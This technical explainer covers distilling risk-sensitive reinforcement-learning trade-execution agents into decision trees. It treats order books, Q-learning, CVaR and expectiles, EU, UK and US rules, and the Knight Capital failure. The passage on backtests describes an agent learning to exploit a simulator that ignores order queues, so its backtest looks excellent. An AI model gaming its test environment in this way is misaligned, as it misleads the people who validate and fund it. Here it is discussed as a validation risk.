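# Distilling risk-sensitive trading agents into decision trees

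## Trading agents, risk and decision trees

A trading agent is a computer program that decides when and how to buy or sell in a financial market. Many trading agents learn by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, observes the results and gradually comes to favour the actions that earn more reward. The training usually produces a large table of numbers or a neural network, which a person cannot easily check. Distilling the agent into a decision tree means writing out or copying its decisions as a short series of yes-or-no tests that a trader or risk manager can follow. This is harder when the agent is risk-sensitive, meaning that its training penalised variable or extreme losses as well as low average returns. A tree that matches such an agent on ordinary days but not on the worst ones loses the protection against large losses that the training was meant to provide.

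These agents often handle execution, where someone else has decided what to sell and the agent works out how. *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Halperin, Kolm and Ritter, 2025) gives the example of selling 100,000 shares of a stock within an hour. At each moment the agent has two basic options. It can place a limit order, which names a price and stays in a queue until a buyer accepts it, or a market order, which trades immediately at the best price available. Traders call the waiting order passive and the immediate one aggressive.

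### The order book

Most exchanges keep these orders in a limit order book, a list of the outstanding offers to buy and sell at each price. The bid is the highest price any buyer offers, and the ask is the lowest price any seller will accept. The spread is the gap between them, and the mid-price is halfway between them. Suppose the bid is $20.00 and the ask is $20.02. A market order to sell brings $20.00 a share. A limit order to sell at $20.02 brings two cents more per share, or $2,000 more for the 100,000 shares, if it fills.

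A limit order may not fill. Most exchanges rank orders by price and then by time of arrival, so a new limit order goes to the back of the queue at its price. As *Latency and liquidity provision in a limit order book* (2015) explains, its execution then depends on a market order arriving later from the other side. If the bid drops from $20.00 to $19.90 in the meantime, the agent still holds the shares and would get ten cents less for each by selling immediately.

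A large market order may fill at worse prices than the best quote. The bid of $20.00 may stand for only 3,000 shares. A larger sell order uses those up and then fills at lower prices, so it "walks the book" (*Non-average price impact in order-driven markets*, 2021). Market impact is the adverse price move that a trader's own orders cause, and it is why traders split a large parent order into many small child orders and spread them over time.

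*Reinforcement Learning for Trade Execution with Market and Limit Orders* (Cheridito and Weiss, 2025) distinguishes this direct impact from indirect impact, in which other traders notice an order and adjust to it. In one of the paper's simulated markets, some traders react to an imbalance between buy and sell orders. A limit order to sell 60 lots (a lot is one unit of the asset) drove the price down because those traders responded by placing sell orders too. So even a passive order can move the price against the trader who places it. Replaying recorded market data cannot reproduce this effect, since the recorded traders do not react to new orders.

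### State, action, reward and policy

In reinforcement learning, the state is the information that the agent has when it acts. In Halperin and colleagues' example, it consists of the shares left to sell, the time left, the price, the spread, the depth of the order book and recent volatility. The action is what the agent does next. *Risk-Sensitive Compact Decision Trees for Autonomous Execution* (Vyetrenko and Xu, 2019) allows two actions, a passive or an aggressive child order. Cheridito and Weiss let their agent divide its remaining lots among a market order, limit orders at several prices and a portion that it holds back.

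The reward measures how well the agent did. Cheridito and Weiss take the cash from each sale and subtract what the same lots would have brought at the bid price when the task began. A market order sells any lots left at the end, so the agent cannot avoid a bad result by never selling.

A policy is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state. To find a good one, many methods estimate Q-values. The Q-value of an action in a given state, written Q(s, a), is the total reward that the agent can expect if it takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards. In Q-learning, the best-known of these methods, the agent starts with rough guesses and corrects one of them after every step:

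Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, and the learning rate α sets the size of the correction. Suppose the agent values waiting at −1.0 tick, where a tick is the smallest price step on the exchange. It waits, no order fills, so the reward is 0, and it reaches a state whose best action it values at −2.0. With γ at 1 and α at 0.1, the expression in brackets is 0 − 2.0 + 1.0 = −1.0, and the value of waiting falls to −1.1. The estimates settle over many thousands of such steps, and the policy is then to take the action with the highest Q-value.

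The method assumes that the current state holds everything relevant to what happens next (the Markov property). Real markets satisfy this only roughly. Halperin and colleagues point out that traders cannot see other participants' intentions or hidden orders, though a richer description of the state helps.

If there are few states, the Q-values fit in a table with one row per state. If there are too many to list, a neural network estimates the Q-values from the state or produces the action directly. Whether a tree can later match the agent exactly depends on whether the agent uses a table or a network.

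### The same average with different risk

Standard reinforcement learning maximises the average total reward and ignores how far single results stray from it. Halperin and colleagues call this risk-neutral and consider it often inadequate for finance. Cheridito and Weiss trained two neural-network agents that differed in the probability distribution from which they drew their actions. Each agent sold 60 lots in a market of purely random traders, in 10,000 simulations. Their average results were practically equal, at 0.71 and 0.72 ticks per lot below the starting bid, but the standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) was 1.00 for one agent and 0.90 for the other. The training did not reward either agent for keeping this number down. An agent that sold everything at the start with one market order would have a standard deviation near zero, but it would sell at a worse price.

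Variance is the average squared distance of the results from their mean, which is the square of the standard deviation. Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average loss over a stated worst fraction of outcomes, such as the worst tenth. The invented example below shows how the two differ. Each policy has ten equally likely results, measured as a cost in cents per share, and a negative cost is a gain.

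| Policy | Cost in the ten cases | Average | Variance | CVaR, worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 1 in five cases, 3 in five | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Rare loss | 1 in nine cases, 11 in one | 2 | 9 | 11 |
| Rare gain | 3 in nine cases, −7 in one | 2 | 9 | 3 |

All three policies cost two cents on average. Variance identifies the steady policy but treats a rare loss and a rare gain as equally bad, which Halperin and colleagues name as its known drawback. CVaR reveals the rare loss but does not distinguish the steady policy from the one with the rare gain, because it measures only the worst cases. *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic* (2026) makes the same distinction, describing CVaR as a measure of the distribution's tail and variance as a measure of its overall spread. An agent trained to reduce variance has therefore not necessarily learned to avoid disasters, so anyone who tests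 it should measure both variance and CVaR.

A CVaR figure means little without the share of worst outcomes it covers. For the rare-loss policy, CVaR is 11 cents over the worst tenth but only 6 over the worst fifth, because the fifth also includes a case with a loss of 1 cent. The share can also include only part of a group of equal outcomes. Krokhmal, Palmquist and Uryasev (2002), in *Portfolio optimization with conditional value-at-risk objective and constraints*, give the general rule that CVaR is a weighted average of the losses beyond the cut-off and the loss at the cut-off, which is the value at risk. The worst 15% of the rare-loss policy consists of 10 percentage points at 11 cents and 5 at 1 cent, which gives a CVaR of about 7.7 cents.

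Bank regulators use the same measure but call it expected shortfall. The Basel Committee's *Calculation of RWA for market risk*, part of the international standard for bank capital, defines it as the average of all potential losses beyond the value at risk. The chapter on banks' internal models, published by the Bank for International Settlements, sets the level at the 97.5th percentile, so expected shortfall is the average loss in the worst 2.5% of outcomes.

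### How a decision tree is read and grown

A decision tree represents a policy as a chain of tests. The reader starts at the top and compares one quantity in the state with a fixed number, the threshold. The answer leads to one of two branches, and so on down to a leaf, an end point that gives the action. Each test is a split, because it divides the possible states into two groups. The depth of the tree is the largest number of tests between the top and any leaf. Here is an invented tree for the sale of the 100,000 shares, with a depth of two and three leaves:

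- If the spread is wider than one tick, wait with a limit order.
- If the spread is one tick:
  - with 20,000 shares or fewer left, wait with a limit order;
  - with more than 20,000 shares left, send a market order.

A program can grow this tree from examples. Take ten recorded states, in six of which the agent waited and in four of which it sent a market order. The program looks for the split that leaves the two groups as uniform as possible, and a common measure for this is Gini impurity:

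G = 1 − Σ pₖ²

Here pₖ is the proportion of states in the group whose action is k, and the sum runs over all actions. G is the chance that two states drawn at random from the group, with replacement, have different actions. It is 0 when every state has the same action. With two actions, its maximum is 0.5, when the states are split evenly between them. For the ten states, G is 1 − 0.6² − 0.4² = 0.48.

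Suppose that the agent waited in all five of the states with a wide spread. That leaves one case of waiting and four market orders in the five states with a narrow spread, which gives that group an impurity of 1 − 0.2² − 0.8² = 0.32. The impurity after this split, weighted by group size, is 0.16. Suppose also that more than 20,000 shares were left in six of the ten states, including all four with market orders. Splitting on the shares left instead gives a weighted impurity of about 0.27. The program tries every quantity and every useful threshold, chooses the split with the lowest weighted impurity, here the one on the spread, and repeats the search inside each group. In the narrow-spread group, splitting on the shares left separates the remaining case of waiting from the four market orders, and the tree is complete. Because the program fixes each split before it looks for the next, it does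 not always find the smallest possible tree.

People often stop growing the tree early to keep it short. A leaf that contains states with different actions then prescribes the majority action. If this tree stopped after its first split, the narrow-spread leaf would prescribe a market order in all five of its states and be wrong in one, so the tree would still agree with the agent in nine of ten states. Whether that is good enough depends on how much money the one wrong action loses. Gini impurity doesn't measure this, because it counts every state equally.

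### Teacher and student

Distillation means fitting a simpler model to the outputs of a more complex one. Here, the trained agent is the teacher, and the tree that imitates its decisions is the student tree. Ringer and Tokic (2026) take the usual approach in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*. They use a trained neural network to generate many states, each paired with the action the network chose, and fit a standard classification tree to these pairs. The fitting does not use the rewards, so the student tree learns which actions the teacher chose but not why they were rewarded.

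A tree can stand in three different relations to an agent, and evidence about one does not carry over to the others.

When an agent's policy is a finite table, as with Vyetrenko and Xu's agent at J.P. Morgan, a decision tree can reproduce it exactly. The tree sorts the table's rows and gives the same action as the table in every state, so any bad trading comes from the table's policy.

A neural network usually has no table for a tree to restate, and a tree of readable size can only approximate the network. If the firm then replaces the network with the tree, every disagreement between the two becomes a different order in the market. The loss in performance varies widely, even on the field's standard test problems. In Ringer and Tokic's experiments, which did not involve finance, the tree scored 488 against the network's 500 at balancing a pole on a cart. At making a simulated animal run,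 it scored 5,023 against 8,898, although it could have up to 1,024 leaves. In one version of a landing task, the tree did better than the network.

The firm may instead keep the network trading and use the tree only to describe it. Mistakes in the tree then lose no money directly, but they can mislead a reviewer who relies on the tree when approving the network. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, uses the term surrogate model for any readable substitute for an opaque policy, and counts 17 works that use a tree for this purpose, more than any other form. The term applies whether the network or the tree places the orders.

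The state has to consist of a modest number of named quantities, because the tests in the tree refer to them. The method therefore does not directly apply to trading agents built on large language models. *Inside the Trading Loop* (Jia, Yu and colleagues, 2026), for example, describes a system in which language-model agents analyse company news and the economy and send reports to a coordinator, which sets the stock weights. A news story does not supply a fixed quantity, like the spread, that a tree could compare with a threshold. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) add in *AI Agent Observability in Finance* that such agents carry memories from one session to the next and do not reliably repeat a decision on identical inputs. A tree would therefore have no stable rule to copy.

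## Why explain a trading agent before giving it capital

Before an agent trades with real money, a firm has to decide whether to run it and how much it may lose. Results on past data help, but they don't show how the agent chooses its orders or when those choices become dangerous. In the invented tree from the previous section, which sells 100,000 shares, the first rule is to wait with a limit order whenever the spread is wider than one tick. This makes sense on a quiet day, because a market order is expensive when the spread is wide and the spread usually narrows again soon. In a falling market, however, spreads tend to widen and stay wide, so the agent would keep waiting with most of the shares unsold while the price fell. A fall of one dollar would cost up to $100,000, whereas selling at once across a spread of five ticks would have cost about $5,000, leaving market impact aside. Anyone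 who reads the tree can find this weakness before the agent trades with real money.

### What each party needs to know

The trader in charge of the agent needs to know which signals drive its orders. In the example, these are the spread and the number of shares left. The time remaining has no effect, which a trader who has to finish within the hour would object to. The risk manager needs to know when losses grow, which here is when the spread is wide and many shares are unsold.

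A model validator, who works independently of the people who built the model, checks whether its logic holds outside the test data. The rule about wide spreads works only if the spread soon narrows. If the spread always narrowed soon in the test period, good results there don't show how the rule would perform when the spread stays wide.

The client who owns the shares probably has little use for the exact thresholds, but it matters to them that the sale may run late or finish at a much worse price in a fast market. Supervisors need to know what kind of strategy the firm runs and what controls constrain it. Under the title *Authorisation and operating conditions for investment firms* in MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment firms, the national authority may require a firm to describe its algorithmic strategies, along with the limits and the main risk controls. An earlier draft would have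 required every firm to supply this description at least once a year, according to the UK government study *Regulatory scrutiny of algorithmic trading systems*.

### Why a good backtest is not enough

A backtest runs a strategy on past market data and records what it would have earned. Even with millions of observations, it can contain very little information about bad markets. Ten years has about 2,520 trading days, and the worst 2.5% of them, the share bank regulators use for expected shortfall (CVaR), is 63 days. Bad days come in clusters. If those 63 fall within three crises, the CVaR estimate depends on three events, each with its own cause. Recording prices every second instead of every day would not increase the number of crises in the data.

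An agent may also be overfitted, meaning that it has learned accidents of its training data that will not recur. Choosing among many versions of an agent has a similar effect. Suppose a firm trains 20 versions with no skill, each with an independent 5% chance of passing the backtest by luck. The probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A reviewer who sees only the version that passed cannot tell that it was lucky.

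The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the Bank of England's banking supervisor, warned in slides for its *Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable* (2025) that the usual safeguard, testing on held-out data, may not be enough. The training and test data come from the same sample, so if the sample is unrepresentative, both are. Many standard tests also assume that the process behind the data stays the same, which may not hold in markets. The PRA added that firms often test on clean data and then use the model in noisy or hostile conditions, so their test results look too good.

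A reinforcement-learning agent can also learn to exploit its simulator. Suppose the simulator fills a limit order as soon as the market price reaches it, ignoring the queue of earlier orders. The agent will learn to place limit orders and wait far too often, because the simulator understates the risk that they won't be filled. Its backtest on the same simulator will still be excellent. Testing on recorded data does not remove the problem, because the data doesn't include other traders' reactions to the agent's orders.

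A readable policy can expose an error of this kind. If a leaf prescribes a limit order with ten seconds left and 50,000 shares unsold, an experienced trader will suspect a fault in the simulator. This works only if the trader recognises the rule as odd and the tree tests the time left. The backtest is still necessary, because nobody can work out a policy's average cost by reading the tree.

### What the rules require

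EU, UK and US law focuses much more on testing, limiting and stopping trading algorithms than on explaining them.

In the EU, the detailed duties are in the European Commission's *Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which the industry calls RTS 6. An execution agent like Vyetrenko and Xu's would come under it. The *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), from the European Securities and Markets Authority, gives the automated choice between aggressive and passive execution as an example of algorithmic trading. The main duties under RTS 6 are:

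- **Testing.** Before using an algorithm, the firm must test, away from its live systems, that it does not behave in unintended ways and that it keeps working in stressed markets. A person whom senior management has designated must authorise its use.
- **Limiting.** The firm must set limits in advance on the number of instruments, the price, value and number of orders, the positions and the number of trading venues. Automatic controls must block orders with an abnormal price or size. After a set number of repeated executions, the system must switch itself off until a designated employee turns it on again.
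- **Stopping.** The firm must be able to cancel all its unexecuted orders immediately, an ability that the regulation calls "kill functionality".
- **Reviewing.** Every year the risk-management function must validate the algorithms and write a report, and the firm must stress-test its systems.

None of these duties requires the firm to explain why an algorithm sent a particular order. The closest provision requires compliance staff to have at least a general understanding of how the firm's algorithms operate. ESMA draws the stronger conclusion from it that trading algorithms should be explainable and that a firm should be able to explain how AI affects the algorithms' decisions. But ESMA's briefing is not binding and doesn't specify what form an explanation should take. A decision tree is one way to meet the expectation, and a good written description might be another.

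ESMA also treats changing an algorithm's decision rules or retraining a machine-learning component as a reason to consider retesting. A firm that replaces a neural network with a student tree has changed the decision rules, so it should not rely on the network's test results.

Algorithmic trading is not on the EU AI Act's list of high-risk systems, which face the Act's strictest conditions short of a ban. ESMA confirmed this in February 2026 and noted that the list is subject to annual review. The Act's transparency rules can still apply to AI systems that deal directly with people, but an agent that only sends orders to an exchange normally does not.

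In November 2010, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, for brokers and dealers with direct access to the markets. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an enforcement order, summarises the rule's requirements. A broker must have controls that prevent erroneous orders and orders above preset credit or capital limits. It must review those controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify them each year. The rule also requires a written description of the controls, but not of the trading strategy.

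Banks have further guidance on model risk, the risk of losses from relying on a faulty or misused model. In April 2026 the US banking agencies replaced their 2011 guidance with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It calls for critical analysis by independent experts and, in general, validation before first use. It lists interpretability measures as one possible way to assess whether a model's design is sound, along with comparison with other models. Banks do not have to use these measures, and the agencies will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, though they may still act against unsafe practices.

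It is unclear whether the US guidance covers a trading agent. The agencies excluded generative and "agentic" AI as too new, but the footnote excluding them does not define "agentic", so a small program that picks between two order types may or may not count as agentic. They also excluded rule-based software that rests on no statistical, economic or financial theory. A student tree consists of fixed rules, but those rules come from a statistically trained agent, so converting a network into a tree probably does not take it outside the guidance. According to KPMG's *Model risk management revised interagency guidance* (2026), the agencies plan to ask for information on AI models, including agentic ones.

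The UK equivalent is the PRA's *SS1/23* (2023), a set of five principles for banks and certain large investment firms with permission to use their own models to calculate capital requirements. It doesn't cover trading firms without that permission. Under these principles, a bank should consider how easily people can explain a model when rating its complexity, which affects how closely the bank should examine it. Opaque models are still allowed. Lagan explains in *Stress-testing models face greater scrutiny under SS1/23* that an April 2026 amendment extended the principles to the models these banks use in stress tests. Breeden and Woods reported in *Letter from Sarah Breeden and Sam Woods to Chancellor* that most participants in the Bank of England's AI roundtables saw no need yet for detailed rules on AI.

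### Knight Capital

The best-known failure of automated order handling is a hard test of the claim that explaining a trading agent protects capital. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed US shares, sent millions of unintended orders in 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million on the resulting positions.

The SEC traced the failure to Knight's order router, a program that split parent orders into child orders and sent them to exchanges. Knight was adding code to the router for a new programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting, that had once activated an old function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but had left it on its servers. Power Peg originally counted the shares bought or sold and stopped when the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved that count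 to a different part of the program and did not retest Power Peg.

In late July 2012 a technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers and missed the eighth. Nobody checked the work. When the market opened on 1 August, the seven servers handled their orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg, which kept sending child orders because it no longer received the count of completed shares. Staff trying to fix the problem removed the new code from the seven working servers, and Power Peg then started on those too. Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 parent orders. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and it had sold short (sold without owning) another $3.15 billion.

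A readable policy would probably not have prevented this. The approved code did what Knight wanted, and the disaster came from different code on a server that everyone thought was up to date. A tree of the approved policy would have described the seven updated servers but not the eighth. Even a tree that runs on every server depends on correct inputs. If the invented tree's count of remaining shares stuck at 100,000 and the spread stayed at one tick, the tree would prescribe market orders indefinitely, though its rules would still look sensible.

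The SEC identified simpler remedies. A second technician could have noticed the missed server. Retesting Power Peg in 2005 could have revealed that it no longer stopped when it should. Knight's systems had also sent staff 97 automatic emails before the market opened, each with the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff did not generally read them.

Enforced limits would have contained the loss even if nobody had found the cause. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions began to collect, but it had not connected that limit to the system that sent orders. Its main monitoring tool displayed positions only after the trades, gave no automatic warnings and did not show the limits. The unwanted positions grew by almost $150 million a minute on average. A clear description of the router might have helped the staff diagnose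 the fault sooner, but at that speed an automatic block would have helped far more. Knight paid $12 million to settle the SEC's first case under the market access rule (SEC, 2013).

### The case for limits and testing instead

Knight's failure supports a broader argument that firms should spend their effort on controls rather than explanation. A position limit works the same way whether a bad order comes from a strange policy, a wrong input or a forgotten server. It also works at machine speed, while a person needs time to read and think. ESMA now expects firms to check the combined size of child orders against the parent order, a check that would have stopped Power Peg even if nobody knew what it was.

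Trading firms already work largely in this way. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) applies RTS 6 in the UK, and its *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) covered ten firms that trade with their own money. All ten had adequate controls on orders before they reached the market. Firms introduced new algorithms slowly, and some began with small pilot trades that staff examined closely. Some also tested their algorithms on past periods of market stress and added new periods to the tests as they occurred. A pilot trade has an advantage over any simulator because the other traders are real and can react.

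Explanations can also give false confidence. The PRA looked at popular tools that estimate how much each input contributes to a model's output, and concluded that using them on an AI model is likely to mislead. These tools assume that the inputs are unrelated, so they can rank the inputs wrongly when the inputs move together, as they often do in real data. Replacing the model with a readable one avoids that problem, but the readable model may perform worse, as it did on Ringer and Tokic's simulated running task. A firm that accepts a worse trading policy so that its staff can read it may lose more money than the explanation saves.

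This is a strong case for having limits, and Knight shows what happens without them. It is a weaker case against explanation, because a limit only caps a loss and gives no reason to think the strategy is worth running. Suppose an agent loses $2,000 a day on average, its daily results have a standard deviation of $20,000, and the firm stops it if it loses $100,000 in a day. The limit will almost never apply, yet the expected loss over 250 trading days is $500,000. The results won't quickly reveal the problem either. If the days are independent, the average over 20 trading days has a standard error (its typical distance from the true value) of about $4,500, more than twice the daily loss the firm is trying to detect. Even after a full year, the standard error is about $1,300, so bad luck could still explain the losses.

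Pilot trades have a related weakness, because a pilot in a calm month does not show what the agent does in a crisis, and small orders do not move the price as the full amount would. The firm can stop the agent, but the kill functionality in RTS 6 cancels orders that have not yet traded and does not sell the shares the firm still holds. If the invented seller waits through the first half of a crash and a limit then stops it, the firm avoids further mistakes by the agent but still owns the shares, which are now worth less.

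An explanation can also improve the tests. The FCA found that some firms' simulations lacked sophistication or appeared to leave out many market scenarios. Testers can use a tree to choose which scenarios to add, since each threshold marks a point at which the agent's behaviour changes. For the invented seller, the obvious addition is a long fall in price with a spread of several ticks. The FCA also found that some compliance staff had limited technical knowledge, which made it hard for them to challenge how algorithms traded. A short set of rules may give such staff something specific to question, although whether people understand trees needs separate evidence.

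The PRA's warning about misleading explanations applies to a tree that only approximates a network. If the spread and volatility rise and fall together in the training data, the tree may test the spread where the network responds to volatility. Their orders will match until volatility jumps while the spread stays narrow, and then a risk manager who trusted the tree will expect the wrong orders. A tree that places the orders itself, or restates a table exactly, does not have this problem because its tests are the policy. That policy may still be bad. A firm could apply every limit in RTS 6 to the invented seller and still have good reason to refuse it capital until someone changes the rule about wide spreads.

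## Training an agent to avoid risk

The hypothetical seller in the previous section waits too long in a falling market. One remedy is to retrain it so that bad results count for more than good ones. The firm then has to define a bad result, which could be a single step that goes worse than expected, a large variance in the cost of the whole order, or a high average cost in the worst outcomes. Agents trained on these objectives can choose different orders in the same state, and some need the loss so far as an input. The definition therefore affects both the behavior a tree must preserve and the quantities it must test.

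### Penalising bad surprises

Vyetrenko and Xu trained their execution agent with a method that Oliver Mihatsch and Ralph Neuneier published in 2002. It changes one part of the Q-learning update from the first section. The expression in brackets there is the temporal-difference error:

d = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

It is positive if the step went better than the Q-value predicted and negative if it went worse. Ordinary Q-learning adds α d to the Q-value. Mihatsch and Neuneier first multiply the error by a factor that depends on its sign:

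U(d) = (1 − β) d if d is positive, and (1 + β) d otherwise

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α U(d)

The risk parameter β lies between −1 and 1. At β = 0.5, a good surprise counts half as much as usual and a bad one counts one and a half times as much. If the Q-value is 0, the learning rate is 0.1 and the order ends the task, a gain of 1 tick would raise the Q-value to 0.05 instead of 0.1, and a loss of 1.5 ticks would lower it to −0.225 instead of −0.15. Over many steps, the estimate settles where the weighted surprises average zero, or E[U(d)] = 0. If β is positive and the results vary, the estimate settles below the true average.

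At β = 0 the method is ordinary Q-learning. As β approaches 1, results that are better than expected have almost no effect, and the Q-value falls towards the worst result that can follow. The agent then picks the action whose worst case is least bad, however unlikely that case is. Negative values of β make the agent seek risk.

Shen, Tobia and colleagues (2014), in *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, proved that the Q-values converge with probability one for a family of such transforms. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions and a discount factor below 1. The agent must also keep trying every action in every state, and the learning rates for each pair must satisfy two conditions:

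Σ α = ∞ and Σ α² < ∞

The learning rate α must shrink, but not so fast that learning stops early. Setting α to 1/n on the nth visit satisfies both conditions. A constant rate of 0.1 does not shrink, so the estimates keep fluctuating.

The proof also requires both slopes of the transform, 1 − β and 1 + β, to be positive. At β = 1 the slope for good surprises is zero, so a Q-value can fall but never rise, even if it starts too low. Vyetrenko and Xu included β = 1 in their runs, and the proof does not apply to that case. They also used eligibility traces, which pass a reward back to the earlier states that led to it, because a passive order may fill many steps after the agent places it. Shen and colleagues' proof covers only the one-step update, without traces.

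No real training run visits every state infinitely often. States such as "wide spread, falling price, most of the order unsold" may occur in only a few episodes, so their Q-values are among the least reliable in the table, even though risk matters most in these states.

### When the agent stops waiting

Suppose the agent has one child order left. A passive order gains 1 tick with probability 0.7 and loses 1.5 ticks with probability 0.3. An aggressive order loses 0.5 ticks for certain. The passive order is better on average, with an expected gain of 0.7 − 0.45 = 0.25 ticks.

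To find its risk-sensitive value m, set the average weighted surprise to zero:

0.7 (1 − β)(1 − m) − 0.3 (1 + β)(1.5 + m) = 0

m = (0.25 − 1.15β) / (1 − 0.4β)

At β = 0, m is the ordinary average, 0.25. At β = 0.5, m is −0.41, which would be the order's average if its chance of losing were 56% instead of 30%. As β approaches 1, m approaches −1.5, the worst case. The market order is worth −0.5 at every β because its outcome is certain. The two orders are worth the same at β = 0.75/1.35, or about 0.56, and above that the agent sends the market order.

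A risk-sensitive Q-value is therefore not a forecast of the average gain. The passive order has a Q-value of −0.41 but still gains 0.25 ticks on average. This difference is important when reading the table or using its Q-values to decide which states matter most in fitting a tree.

In this one-step case, m is a known statistical quantity called an expectile. The expectile of a reward X at level τ is the number m for which

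τ E[(X − m)⁺] = (1 − τ) E[(m − X)⁺]

where the superscript + means that negative differences count as zero. The left side is the weighted average amount by which results exceed m, and the right side is the weighted average shortfall. Mihatsch and Neuneier's condition has weights 1 − β and 1 + β in the same places. Dividing both by 2 gives τ = (1 − β)/2. The level is 0.5 for a neutral agent, which gives the mean, and 0.25 at β = 0.5. This does not mean the worst quarter of outcomes. The CVaR of the passive order over its worst quarter is a loss of 1.5 ticks, whereas its expectile at level 0.25 is a loss of only 0.41, because the expectile also takes the gains into account.

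The expectile separates the three policies in the first section, which all cost 2 cents on average. At β = 0.5, the risk-adjusted cost is 2.5 cents for the steady policy, 2.64 for the one with the rare gain and 3.5 for the one with the rare loss. Neither variance nor CVaR over the worst tenth separated all three.

### Risk over many steps

A real order takes many steps, and the method applies the transform at each one. Shen and colleagues show that the resulting objective is nested. The agent takes the risk-adjusted value of the last step, adds it to the reward of the step before, adjusts the sum for risk, and so on back to the start. This generally differs from adjusting the total result for risk once.

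Suppose an agent with β = 0.5 faces two fair coin flips, each of which wins or loses 1 tick, with no discounting. If it learns only the total, it values the pair at −0.67. If it sees the flips one at a time, it values each at −0.5, or −1 for the pair. The possible totals and their probabilities are the same in both cases, but the agent applies a larger penalty in the second because the result arrives as two surprises instead of one. For flips like these, splitting the same total variance over four times as many steps doubles the penalty.

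This matters in Vyetrenko and Xu's design, where any change in a state variable starts a new step. They divide each variable into bins, and narrower bins create more steps. Retraining an agent with narrower bins and the same β may therefore unintentionally make it more cautious.

An important advantage of the nested form is that the best action depends only on the current state, as in ordinary Q-learning. A plan that is best at the start therefore stays best later, a property called time consistency. *Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning via Dynamic Time-Consistent Risk Measures* (Yu and Shen, 2023) defines it for two reward sequences that are identical up to some later time. If one sequence is at least as good from that time on, it must also be at least as good when judged from the start.

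### Other ways to penalise risk

The classic objective in execution, from Robert Almgren and Neil Chriss, is to minimise the expected cost plus a constant λ times the variance of the cost. Traders find λ intuitive, but the original method fixes the whole schedule before the first order and assumes linear market impact and independent price returns. In the example above, the passive order has a variance of 1.31, so the agent would switch to the market order at λ = 0.57. With the same λ, the agent would also refuse a 10% chance of winning 10 ticks with no possible loss, because the average gain of 1 is smaller than the penalty of 0.57 × 9. Mihatsch and Neuneier's method never refuses such an offer, because an option that is never worse cannot have a lower value.

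Another approach applies a utility function, a curve that gives losses extra weight, directly to each reward. This is easy to add to existing software, but it measures losses from zero instead of from what the agent expected. If the two slopes 1 − β and 1 + β apply to the rewards, the market order's certain loss of 0.5 ticks also grows. At β = 0.5, the market order is worth −0.75 and the passive order −0.325. At every β up to 1, the agent still chooses to wait with the passive order instead of placing the safe market order.

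Shen and colleagues used more flexible curves to compare a utility on rewards with a utility on errors in an investment game with 30 people. The error-based model explained the players' choices much better. This doesn't show which objective suits a trading firm, because it is evidence only about how people behave.

Exponential utility applies a curve to the total reward R. With θ as the degree of risk aversion, the agent maximises

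−(1/θ) log E[exp(−θR)] ≈ E[R] − (θ/2) Var[R]

The approximation holds for small θ. For larger θ, the formula penalises rare large losses more than the variance alone would. In the example, the agent switches to the market order near θ = 1.05, where the exact value of the passive order is −0.50 and the approximation gives −0.44.

Jonnalagadda, Namboori and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Expectation*, prefer exponential utility to CVaR, which they criticise as time-inconsistent and hard to optimise. (Their formula has the opposite sign, so negative values of their parameter mean risk aversion.) Exponential utility is difficult to learn from samples because it takes the logarithm of an average, which makes a simple sample estimate biased. Their algorithm replaces the logarithm with a bound that is easier to compute, but the bound introduces its own error. The algorithm also optimises a nested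 version of the objective, which gets closer to the version for the total reward as risk aversion approaches zero.

To target CVaR, many researchers use distributional reinforcement learning, in which the agent estimates the whole distribution of its total reward instead of only the average. A common shortcut is to pick, at each step, the action whose remaining reward has the best CVaR. In *Risk-sensitive actor-critic with static spectral risk measures*, Moghimi and Ku explain that this does not necessarily optimise the CVaR of the total reward, or even a properly nested CVaR. They trained agents that differed only in how they applied a related risk measure, using a simulated asset whose price returns to a long-term mean. At higher levels of risk aversion, the agents that reapplied the measure at each step were more conservative and earned less on average.

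Yu and Shen keep time consistency by combining the average and the CVaR of each step's reward. At every step, the agent must therefore also choose a cut-off below which rewards count as bad, and carry it forward to the next step. They tested the method only on two very small problems. In *Risk-Averse Learning by Temporal Difference Methods*, Kose and Ruszczynski (2020) proved that temporal-difference learning under nested risk measures converges with probability one, and tried it on a transportation problem. These methods have firmer theory than the CVaR shortcut, but limiting the risk at each step does not limit the loss from the whole order.

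### When the tree needs the loss so far

If a firm cares about the CVaR of the whole order, the best action can depend on how the order has gone so far. Suppose the agent has two child orders to place, each with the odds given earlier. It has placed the first passively and now chooses how to place the second. The table lists the four possible policies. The CVaR columns show losses in ticks, while a positive average total is a gain.

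| After a gain | After a loss | Average total | CVaR, worst 40% | CVaR, worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | Passive | 0.50 | 1.06 | 2.75 |
| Aggressive | Passive | −0.03 | 0.81 | 2.75 |
| Passive | Aggressive | 0.28 | 1.63 | 2.00 |
| Aggressive | Aggressive | −0.25 | 1.38 | 2.00 |

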